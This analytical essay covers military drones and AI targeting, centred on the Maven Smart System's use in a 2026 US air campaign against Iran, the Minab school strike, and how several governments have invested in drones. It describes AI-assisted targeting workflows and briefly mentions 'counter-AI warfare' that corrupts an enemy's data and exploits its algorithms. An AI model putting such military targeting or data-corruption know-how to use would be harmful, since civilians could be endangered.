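GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones, if hardware limits and current gains in efficiency continue. This estimate excludes the time needed to make the model fast enough, train it on military images and test it against an enemy trying to fool it. GovAI therefore advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots while preparing for rapid improvement. Even when the models fit, smoke, rain and damaged landscapes will remain difficult for cameras. Extra sensors could help, but they would add weight to aircraft that are useful mainly because they are small and cheap.

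## What did AI targeting in the Iran war prove?

Weight and battery power limit the AI that a drone can carry, but targeting software can run on servers far from the fighting. The United States used such software on a larger scale than ever before when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Military staffs used the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, to plan the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. On the first day, an apparently American missile also hit a primary school in the city of Minab, where about 120 children died.

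### From sensor data to a proposed target

Maven combines data from many sources on one map. In 2024 Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box round each possible target, which an analyst then checks.

A user who selects one of these targets gets a ranked list of the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks an option from the list, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staffs used to do this with eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand.

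Maven also includes a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which helps analysts question the data in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and work out possible courses of action. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that Claude does not find the targets in the pictures (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

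People therefore make decisions at two points, when an analyst accepts a label and when a user orders a strike. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up these decisions without lowering the quality of judgement. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this for the Iran war, such as how long reviewers took or how many proposals they rejected. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

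### What the figures count

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* attributes the total of 13,000 to a White House accounting of 8 April. Stanley repeated it in a speech that credited Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. The much higher figures for processing targets come from a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official whom Manson quotes anonymously in her book. In Steckler's account of those figures, computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000.

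| Figure | Who supplied it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 in the first 24 hours | US Central Command | Targets struck |
| Over 13,000 in 38 days | The White House | Targets struck |
| Under 100 a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | An anonymous official in Manson's book | Targets that staff could process |
| Hours or days cut to seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command | Time taken by unspecified steps |

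The campaign averaged 342 targets a day, about 7% of the 5,000 a day that the official said staff could process. At that rate, staff could have processed the whole campaign's targets in under three days. Something else probably limited the pace, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Axios's sources, who said that Cooper told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Staff may also process thousands of candidates and reject most of them. The 5,000 would then measure how many candidates they can sort, which is useful but different from finding 5,000 real targets.

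The baseline is doubtful too. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If it was not much more than double, the US military was already striking several hundred targets a day without this software. In that case, the official's "under 100" may describe one office's output.

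The evidence that AI targeting saves staff is clearer. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 war that had more than 2,000 staff. The exercises had no real enemy, but they compared two ways of doing the same job.

### Does the speed show that AI has changed war?

Many observers thought so. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* reports that Paul Scharre of CNAS spoke of an "age of AI warfare". Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, makes a more detailed case in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. She cites Cooper's statement that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. She also cites the head of Air Force Special Operations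 Command, who said AI had cut the time for threat warnings to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is more persuasive than the target count because a crew can use an early warning to avoid a missile. Comparing aircraft losses with and without the tool would show how much it helped.

Steckler accepts that Maven made the strikes faster and more numerous, but argues that this did not bring strategic success or change how America fights. He compares the target totals to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, a notoriously poor measure of success.

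*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, by the long-time defence analyst Arquilla, argues that AI cannot fix strategic bombing because the problem is trying to win a war by bombing the enemy's homeland. American bombers flattened North Korean cities, but the war ended in a draw. The United States dropped more bombs by weight on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany and lost the war. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out for weeks, until American aircraft switched to supporting local fighters on the ground. Arquilla grants that bombing helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo in 1999.

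Events in Iran fit Arquilla's pattern. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over. In June, *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) found that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz, according to O'Connor.

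The campaign's failure is good evidence against the idea that faster targeting wins wars, but it doesn't show much about how well the software worked. If bombing alone could not make Iran's government give in, the campaign would have failed whether it used perfect software or none. The same reasoning weakens Cooper's claim of success as evidence for Maven, since a much stronger air force might have degraded Iran's forces with older tools. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the strike totals need not be due to AI.

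Arquilla's complaint is about strategic bombing, but he is enthusiastic about AI in other roles, including maintenance, logistics and close support of troops. He writes that in a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning, a small force that used AI to manage its reconnaissance soundly beat a much larger one. He is too optimistic about drone swarms, calling their coordination a "relatively straightforward programming matter". As he notes, Ukrainian crews often let AI finish an attack, but the head of Ukraine's military AI centre has described swarms as still in testing.

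### Counting strikes and measuring effect

A count of targets struck measures an air force's output. Its effect is what the enemy could no longer do, or chose to stop doing, as a result. Suppose 300 sites provide nearly all of an enemy's ability to launch missiles. An air force that destroys them in the first week has achieved most of the possible effect, and striking another 12,700 sites would multiply the count by 43 but add little to the effect. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

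To measure the effect of the strikes, analysts would need to know how many missiles and drones Iran could still launch each week, how long damaged sites stayed out of use, and how many tankers were getting through the strait. To credit Maven with any of the change, they would also have to estimate what the same aircraft and staff would have achieved without it.

The American military has a procedure for part of this, called battle damage assessment. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* describes its three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to judge how the strike affected the wider mission.

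Officials can have reasons to avoid that last stage. In 2025 a third-stage review found that American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities had not "obliterated" the country's capabilities, contrary to Trump's claim. The agency's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources say that as of early July 2026 nobody had ordered the third stage for the strike on the Minab school. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace it.

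### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Death counts range from 156, including 120 children, to 182, reported by Iranian state media. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the compound that day, and Just Security points out that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Within a week, the first two stages of the American assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible.

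The first of three explanations in press reports is old intelligence. Central Command built the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Arquilla says the data predated the school's opening, a decade before the strike. Better evidence was easy to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Google Earth images showed a play area there as early as 2017.

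Other reports blame ignored warnings. The software staff used to develop targets carried alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The Decoder reports that the military also missed an analyst's note that the site was a school.

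The third explanation is over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Former military officials instead told Semafor that human error had caused the strike, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

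As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings, leaving AI's role in the strike unresolved. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first report in April, but the command held on to it. The US official told Cohen that the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further study. In July Trump doubted that there could be a conclusive report. In October a UN mission said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

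### Why the blame is hard to divide

The three explanations are compatible because each could describe a different step in the same mistake. In a hypothetical example, a staff receives 1,000 proposed targets, ten of which are based on outdated records. Reviewers with enough time catch nine of the ten, but hurried reviewers catch only five and approve the other five. Correct records would have prevented all five mistakes, and more time would have prevented four. The shares due to bad records (100%) and hurry (80%) add up to 180% because four of the mistakes needed both causes.

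AI could add to the rush by giving reviewers more proposals than they can check. It could also increase automation bias because, as Kane and Chaudhry warn, its recommendations are fluent and include precise coordinates. But commanders set a campaign's pace, and they could have demanded the same pace from an overworked staff without AI.

Arquilla calls Minab a "man-machine failure" and blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo. He calculates that 500 targets a day leave just under three minutes for each, but that assumes the staff considers one target at a time. Fifty teams working in parallel would have about 2.4 hours per target. The reports of bypassed warnings are better evidence that the reviews were rushed.

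David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision to strike the school. That is likely, because Maven requires a user to order each strike, good or bad. The more important questions are what that person saw and whether they had time to question it. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) recounts that investigators found the ship's Aegis system had performed as designed and its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps argues that commanders cannot diagnose such mistakes without records of which inputs shaped a recommendation. The public does not know whether the person who approved the Minab strike saw the alerts.

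*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) points to earlier American errors in Afghanistan. A strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people in 2015, and a strike elsewhere in the country killed ten civilians in 2021. These cases show that the military could make such mistakes without Maven, but they don't show whether Maven made the one in the Iran war more likely.

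Speed also multiplies errors that AI did not introduce. If one approved target in 1,000 is wrong, a force makes about one mistake every ten days at 100 strikes a day, and about one every day at 1,000. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that errors often came from assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks could speed up those errors. The actual error rate in Iran is unknown. Arquilla reports that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals, but Israeli strikes, which the total of 13,000 leaves out, may account for some of them.

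### What carries over to a stronger enemy

Iran could threaten American aircraft but could not stop them from striking hundreds of targets a day. A state that expects to face strong air defences and jamming can therefore learn only part of what it needs from this campaign, as was the case with American drone operations over Iraq and Afghanistan.

The campaign showed that a large military can run much of its targeting through one system during a war. Classified use of Maven rose by 89% in a month, and its language tools processed up to about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. Stanley said his biggest fear was that computing power might not keep up. Dependence on computing power would be more dangerous against an enemy able to attack data centres and communications.

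Maven also needs images and signals to work on. An enemy that shot down reconnaissance drones, jammed their links and put out decoys would leave it with less and worse data. Its accuracy can depend heavily on conditions. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, Air Force Times reports. The software has improved since. When American staffs first used Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, its algorithms could not yet handle snow or tanks. Engineers were able to retrain them overnight partly because satellites and other sensors kept supplying images.

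Fast targeting might matter more against a stronger enemy. In Iran the US military seems to have had more processing capacity than it could use, but against mobile launchers that fire and move within minutes, saving a few minutes could decide whether a strike is possible. This cannot be tested with data from the Iran campaign, because nobody has published separate results for moving and fixed targets.

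A foreign government also shouldn't expect similar results from buying similar software. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* attributes the American performance to decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people. Maven may also use a different model in the next war, because the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their products for the military after a dispute over limits on its use.

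The failure at Minab is probably a better guide to a war against a larger, better-defended country than the speed of the targeting is. Records of buildings go out of date whether or not the enemy has good air defences. Such a country would have more sites to keep track of, and its defences would make it harder to send a drone to check them.

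## Have governments underinvested, overreacted or both?

The Pentagon had been developing Maven for almost nine years when its staffs used it against Iran, but the Pentagon has been less consistent with drones. American leaders have neglected promising results from drones and have also kept paying for drones that did not work, and in one programme they did both.

### Apaches and Shadows

In 2006 a US Army aviation brigade in Iraq teamed drones from Task Force ODIN with Apache attack helicopters. According to Steckler, the brigade's commander said missions succeeded 80% of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95% when they worked together. This was weak evidence about a major war, because the estimate came from the officer in charge and the enemy could do little about drones, but it was a good reason to keep experimenting. The task force had constantly upgraded its hardware and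 software and used drones for jobs that crewed aircraft could not do, such as watching an area without a break.

The Army did not build on this. In 2014 it began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, as a stopgap while it retired its old scout helicopters. The Shadow was familiar because ground brigades had flown it for years, and its manufacturer had designed it so that an Apache pilot could take control of it. But the drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its controls also fitted badly into the cockpit, so a busy crew had to look away from the helicopter's own sensors to use it. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that aviation units saw the drone as "just a liability", although infantry units had valued it for reconnaissance.

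Some squadrons eventually left their Shadows behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It published papers praising the pairing months after announcing its end. In 2021 the Army had named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persevering with the Shadow.

The Army first underinvested, then overreacted. It did too little with the 2006 result, then kept spending after its own units had shown that the chosen drone did not suit the job. Doubt and lack of money explain little of this, since Army leaders praised the idea throughout and clearly had the funds. Steckler blames a culture that rewards officers for persisting and reporting success, and gives junior leaders few ways to report problems, which amounts to a shortage of organisational capital. Steckler took part in the programme, so is not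 a neutral witness. Only the Army's internal papers could show whether senior officers knew that squadrons were leaving the drones at home.

In 2016, while the Army was still trying to make the Shadow work, Major General Michael Lundy, who ran its aviation centre, rejected calls for more drones. He said the Army already had thousands, and "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." He was worried about crewed aircraft at a time of tight budgets and did not say that drones were useless, so more evidence about drones might have changed little.

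The remark was more reasonable at the time than it looks now. Cheap FPV drones had not yet transformed the fighting in Ukraine, and Russian jammers could interfere with the American drones of the time, so buying more of the same models could easily have wasted money. The stronger criticism is that the Army ran too few experiments to find out which other models and methods might work.

The other services had similar arguments. Robert Gates, as defence secretary, struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that Predator and Reaper drones had a lasting place in their service. The Navy spent more than a decade on a carrier drone for surveillance and strike, then turned it into a refuelling tanker. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Kathleen Hicks, deputy defence secretary under President Biden, and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman write that many people blamed cultural resistance for the Navy's decision,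 but that it may still have been the wisest course. The case therefore doesn't show whether the Navy was prejudiced against drones or made a sound judgement about one design.

### A radar aircraft in the open

The strongest recent evidence of underinvestment concerns defence against drones and missiles. In March 2026 an attack destroyed an American E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft used to watch the sky and direct other aircraft, as it stood in the open at a Saudi airbase about 700 kilometres from Iran. The US Air Force had had three years of warning. *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions*, a 2026 study from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that a Russian aircraft of the same kind came under attack on the ground near Minsk in 2023.

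That one attack was enough warning to protect aircraft on the ground, which doesn't depend on immature technology. But the loss alone doesn't explain why the E-3 was exposed. Commanders may have underrated the threat, lacked shelters large enough for the aircraft, or knowingly accepted the risk to keep it near the fighting.

There is more evidence about interceptor drones, which ram or explode beside an attacking drone. By late 2024, according to the Lowy Institute, Ukraine had interceptors costing $1,000 to $5,000 that could stop about 70% of Russia's Shaheds. A Shahed costs at least $35,000 to build, and a Patriot interceptor costs more than $3 million. At $5,000 each and a 70% success rate, Ukraine would spend about $7,100 on interceptors for each Shahed it stopped. This leaves out crews and radars, but even if the 70% figure is too high, the interceptors would cost less than the Shaheds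 they destroyed as long as more than one in seven worked.

The Pentagon had been watching Ukrainian interceptors work for more than a year before it made its first reported inquiry about buying them in March 2026, after the war with Iran had begun. A 2024 Defense One investigation, cited by the Lowy Institute, suggests that parts of the military had not studied the war in Ukraine closely. The Marine Corps had not interviewed Ukrainian personnel directly, and the Navy could not describe how it was studying the war, although both could have asked Ukraine for information.

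The Lowy Institute concludes that the West's failure to learn is "not a resource problem" but one of culture and leadership, yet money was evidently part of the problem in Australia. The institute itself reports that successive Australian governments cut armed drone programmes, that cost-cutting left the army less money for innovation, and that inflation has reduced the defence budget's purchasing power by more than 7% since 2020.

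In the United States, senior officials did not doubt the threat from drones. In September 2024 the Pentagon announced that it would use part of its Replicator programme to mass-produce equipment for detecting and destroying them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). This suggests that the failure was more one of delivery. The Lowy Institute describes a culture of slow procurement and promotions for cautious managers, which is largely what Horowitz means by low organisational capital. Another report from Ukraine would do little to change that culture.

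### What Replicator bought

Hicks launched Replicator in August 2023. Hicks and Sherman say its main purpose was to deter China, though observers often treat it as an answer to Ukraine's drones. It was also meant to help new weapons move from working prototype to large-scale production, a step at which many fail. Replicator therefore only partly reflects how the Pentagon interpreted the war in Ukraine.

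Replicator aimed to deliver thousands of drones by its deadline but delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. The price alone does not make buying them a mistake, since American forces in the Pacific need drones with longer range than a $1,000 FPV. Buying a model with a known weakness is harder to defend, unless its maker had fixed the problem. Steckler reports that a committee of officers from the services chose the drones, and that some members may have lacked the technical knowledge to do so.

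Replicator's former director, T.S. Allen, disputes that it failed. He says the programme was on course to meet its goal when he left, a few months before the deadline (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*), and that thousands more drones were on contract. But the exact numbers are classified (The Washington Times, 2025), so outsiders cannot tell a late programme from a failed one. The Pentagon's statements do not help much. According to Responsible Statecraft, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 of "enormous strides" towards the target, two months before the military missed it.

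Replicator's problem seems to have been capacity. Deputy Secretary Hicks believed in it, and Hegseth apparently did too, but Hicks gave it no budget of its own because she hoped to avoid new bureaucracy. It had to use the services' money and existing contracts, which two officials who worked on it told Steckler were a major cause of its troubles. Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) adds that many of the systems on offer were unfinished, and that the Pentagon failed to buy software that could command large groups of different drones.

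The Pentagon promised too much with Replicator, but it didn't overreact, because the program did little to weaken existing forces. The Pentagon's main error was to buy drones without enough of what makes them useful.

The newer Drone Dominance programme could repeat that error on a larger scale. It offers more than $1 billion in contracts and concentrates on small FPV drones, according to a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). A fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter won the first round with 99.3 points out of 100, over ten points ahead of the runner-up. Letting foreign companies compete was a sensible way to use Ukraine's experience. But the judges scored qualities such as ease of use and speed of production, which are weak evidence of how often a drone hits an enemy who is jamming, hiding and shooting back.

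Training may limit American use of small attack drones more than hardware does. The US Army's new course on them lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps' courses take between two and fifteen days. Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. If purchases grow faster than training, American units will have too few people who can fly their drones well.

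### An AI-first force with fewer testers

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the military to become an "AI-first" force in all its parts and predicted that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". He issued it several weeks before the war with Iran began, so Maven's performance there cannot have inspired it. The strategy may have drawn on the war in Ukraine, but it also followed the White House's July 2025 plan to "aggressively adopt" AI in the armed forces.

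The Pentagon's cuts to weapons testing are better evidence of overreaction than its ambitious AI strategy, because a strategy by itself requires few sacrifices. In May 2025 it ordered cuts of nearly 74% to its testing office's staff and 80% to the office's budget. Two former directors of testing warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The cuts came before the AI strategy, and no public evidence shows that enthusiasm for AI caused them. But together the two decisions mean that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster while reducing its ability to find out whether it works.

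Fewer tests may also slow adoption. A US warship's captain put off installing an AI software update in 2024, while the Navy was fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The captain was unsure about using the system in combat, according to a defence official whom Steckler interviewed. Good tests and training might have changed the captain's mind. The belief-versus-capacity test is hard to apply to such a case, because the captain's doubt came from the Navy's failure to prepare its crews.

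### Reading the $54.6 billion request

In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion for the group, up from $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) puts the increase at 24,070%.

That percentage exaggerates the change. An official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the request brings the department's drone efforts together for the first time, including purchases, training and upkeep, so part of the increase may come from moving existing work into one account. Also, only $1 billion was in the ordinary budget. The administration put the rest into a reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. An analyst quoted in Air & Space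 Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* says the Pentagon would spread that part over five years. The same request can therefore look enormous or modest:

| What the figure covers | Amount | Share of the defence total |
|---|---|---|
| All drones and counter-drone technology, 2027 request | $75 billion | 5% of $1.5 trillion |
| DAWG, 2027 request | $54.6 billion | 3.6% of $1.5 trillion |
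| DAWG in one year, with the reconciliation money spread evenly over five | About $11.7 billion | 0.8% of $1.5 trillion |
| DAWG, ordinary budget only | $1 billion | Under 0.1% of $1.15 trillion |
| DAWG, 2026 | $226 million | About 0.02% of $1 trillion |

The $75 billion total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Spending 5% of a defence budget on drones and defences against them is not obviously too much after four years of war in Ukraine.

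It is unclear whether DAWG could use the money well. The Defense One article questions whether an office with a budget of $226 million has the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to handle $54.6 billion, and notes that the military still has no established doctrine for drone swarms. In September 2026 the general who directs the group told a conference that special forces soldiers in one exercise were using six to eight kinds of drone, each requiring different skills. The general wanted to cut these to one or two, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026).

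The same general justified the spending by comparing a $100,000 drone with the $2 billion ship it could attack. The comparison leaves out how many drones an enemy would need to get one through the ship's defences and how much damage that one would do.

Congress has not yet agreed to the plan. The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for DAWG in its defence bill, and none of the congressional spending bills relied on the reconciliation money (Washington Technology, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, 2026). In mid-October Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). Without that money, DAWG's budget would be more than four times the previous year's, but less than 2% of what the administration wanted.

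The administration has only requested the money, so it has not yet overreacted by overspending. The greater danger may come if Congress refuses the request. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would then consider how many of its most advanced weapons it was "willing to sacrifice" for cheap autonomous ones. If the Pentagon cut proven forces to pay for an unproven replacement because money was short, it would be taking the gamble that Kuo warns about. The size of the risk would depend on which weapons it gave up.

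### A command named after a battle

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star officer. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars". Hegseth said that what matters is a system built to adapt. His view fits the combat evidence better than the claim that drones have made tanks obsolete.

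A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which outnumbered English archers with longbows defeated a French army in heavy armour. Vincent, a reporter for the defence news site DefenseScoop, points out that France went on to win the war. The name therefore unintentionally illustrates the risk of drawing too much from one victory.

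The team's leaders set out their timetable in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They want to propose a commander to the president by 7 January and begin operations by 1 October 2027. The services were to receive instructions on new careers in robotics by 4 December. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

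The command tries to solve a real problem. The Shadow went to helicopter units that had little use for it, and nobody with authority over drones specifically could object. A commander whose career depended on drones might have stopped the programme earlier or tried something better. New career paths would also let people gain experience with drones without giving up their chances of promotion.

It also creates risks. Drones work best when infantry, artillery and electronic warfare units use them together, and a separate command could pull them away from those units. The Pentagon has also been reorganising quickly. In July Hegseth had created a single manager for all drone programmes (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The Army is setting up its own command for autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*), and every service will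 have a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Several overlapping headquarters could produce the same divided responsibility that slowed Replicator.

The command, unlike a larger order for drones, is an attempt to build organisational capital. It will have worked if ordinary brigades and ships fight differently in a few years.

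### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine underinvested at first. Some senior leaders resisted FPV drones and, initially, fibre-optic ones because they looked low-tech, and Russia gained an early lead. The cable was also very expensive at first, which probably contributed. The evidence can't show whether leaders with more faith in the idea would have paid for the cable, or whether cheaper cable would have won them over.

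The government has since cut the approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that the army did not worry about fielding a poor drone, because "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Overreaction is less harmful when weapons are cheap, since an army can abandon them without losing much.

It is harder to say whether Ukraine now relies too much on drones. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that drone units make up 20% of the force's personnel and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. Even if these figures are right, they don't show whether Ukraine should assign its next recruit to a drone unit, because that recruit may be more useful in a thinly held trench.

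Ukraine's choices also reflect its shortages. In *Innovation and Adaptation*, a US Army War College study of the war's third year, Bolton and Nagl (2026) describe armed drones as Ukraine's main means of wearing down the enemy because it lacks enough artillery. They say it also relies on drones for reconnaissance, partly because its brigades have few specialised scouts. An army with plenty of artillery and scouts would have less reason to spend so heavily on drones.

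Russia has learned quickly in some areas. It now launches 3,000 to 5,000 long-range attack drones a month, by the Lowy Institute's count. Bolton and Nagl say it has copied many Ukrainian innovations and sometimes overtaken them, although its centralised command has limited what it gets from AI tools and drones. Jack Watling, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes a Russian method of attack in which infantry and armoured troops pin down a Ukrainian unit, drones and artillery wear it down, and aircraft then drop glide bombs on it. This method combines new weapons with old ones and does not look like an overreaction to drones.

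But Russia ignored at least one clear warning. After the attack on its radar aircraft near Minsk in 2023, its bombers were still parked within reach of small drones when Ukraine carried out Operation Spiderweb in June 2025. This suggests that Russia's air force had much the same trouble acting on evidence as the American one, although the Lowy Institute contrasts slow Western learning with a fast "authoritarian knowledge market" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

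The United States has also copied an enemy's weapon, reverse-engineering the Shahed to make its LUCAS attack drone. The small American company that builds LUCAS won a contract worth only $30 million in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Large parts of the American military learn slowly, but this case shows that the military can move fast with a simple design, a small contractor and a procurement programme made for speed.

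### What China appears to be learning

Lee and Bondar traced changes in China's training, purchases and forces to the war in Ukraine. China is also reportedly teaching soldiers "counter-AI warfare", which involves corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and attacking its data centres. Steckler mentions this as a problem for American AI. It also suggests that China is responding to AI weapons partly by countering them, which is a reasonable choice for a state that expects to face an opponent with better models.

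China has fewer industrial limits than its rivals. Chinese companies hold over 80% of the global commercial drone market and supply many of the parts in other countries' drones. If the Chinese army used drones poorly, the cause would more likely be its organisation and training, which are the hardest things for outsiders to judge, than a shortage of drones.

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether China has underinvested or overreacted. Its army has not fought with these weapons, and outsiders see only some of its spending. Even a Chinese training manual that mentions Ukraine doesn't show that units can apply what it teaches.

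### Stated lessons in Europe

Britain's government set out its reading of the war in its 2025 Strategic Defence Review. As Zagorodnyuk quotes it, the review says that armies now use uncrewed and autonomous systems "to generate mass and lethality", and that these systems are changing the economics of defence. It recommends a "high-low" mix of many cheaper systems and a few advanced ones. This is a cautious reading because it adds drones without assuming that they can replace everything else. The review only states what Britain intends, so underinvestment would show up in later budgets and training programmes.

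The case for cheap defences became clearer in September 2025, when 19 Russian drones entered Poland's airspace. NATO intercepted them, but Zagorodnyuk says this cost far more than the drones did. NATO has since begun an initiative on layered drone defences, and several countries have partnered with Ukraine to produce drones and interceptors.

The Lowy Institute found that European states that had bought counter-drone equipment often lacked the doctrine, training and procurement rules to use it well. Those governments believed in the threat enough to pay for equipment, so what they lacked seems to be organisational capital. States that bought little may have doubted the threat, had tight budgets or relied on American protection, and their spending alone is not enough to tell which.

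Some of the doubt in Europe comes from industry. In March 2026 Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms company Rheinmetall, dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations. Zagorodnyuk treats the remarks as typical of a view held in parts of the Western military and defence industry. Rheinmetall sells expensive conventional weapons and has an interest in the question, so the remarks are weak evidence about drones. They also don't show what Germany's government believes.

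### Revolution or gradual change?

How much governments should spend depends partly on whether drones have changed war fundamentally. Zagorodnyuk argues that they have. He defines a revolution in military affairs as new technology leading to new ways of fighting and forcing lasting changes in how militaries organise themselves, so a new weapon alone is not enough. He says railways and the telegraph transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century but left the basic logic of the battlefield largely intact. In a revolution, established methods stop working, and an army that keeps using them can no longer compete.

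Zagorodnyuk sees several signs of this in Ukraine. Precise weapons used to be scarce and expensive, and both sides now use them in huge numbers. Controlling the sky with fighter aircraft no longer protects troops from drones flying a few hundred metres above the ground. Ukraine can attack depots, headquarters and air defences between 30 and 300 kilometres behind the front without winning air superiority. NATO would have relied on crewed aircraft and costly missiles for such attacks. He also counts constant adaptation as a military ability in its own right.

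Stephen Biddle is prominent among those who think drones are changing warfare gradually. If his explanation of the 1991 Gulf War also holds for drones, skill and tactics matter as much as the drones themselves. The record of drones in Libya, which Calcara, Gilli and Gilli studied, and the fate of the TB2 in Ukraine both support this view. But the study of Libya came out in 2022, before FPV drones caused most of the casualties in Ukraine, so its best evidence concerns larger and more expensive aircraft.

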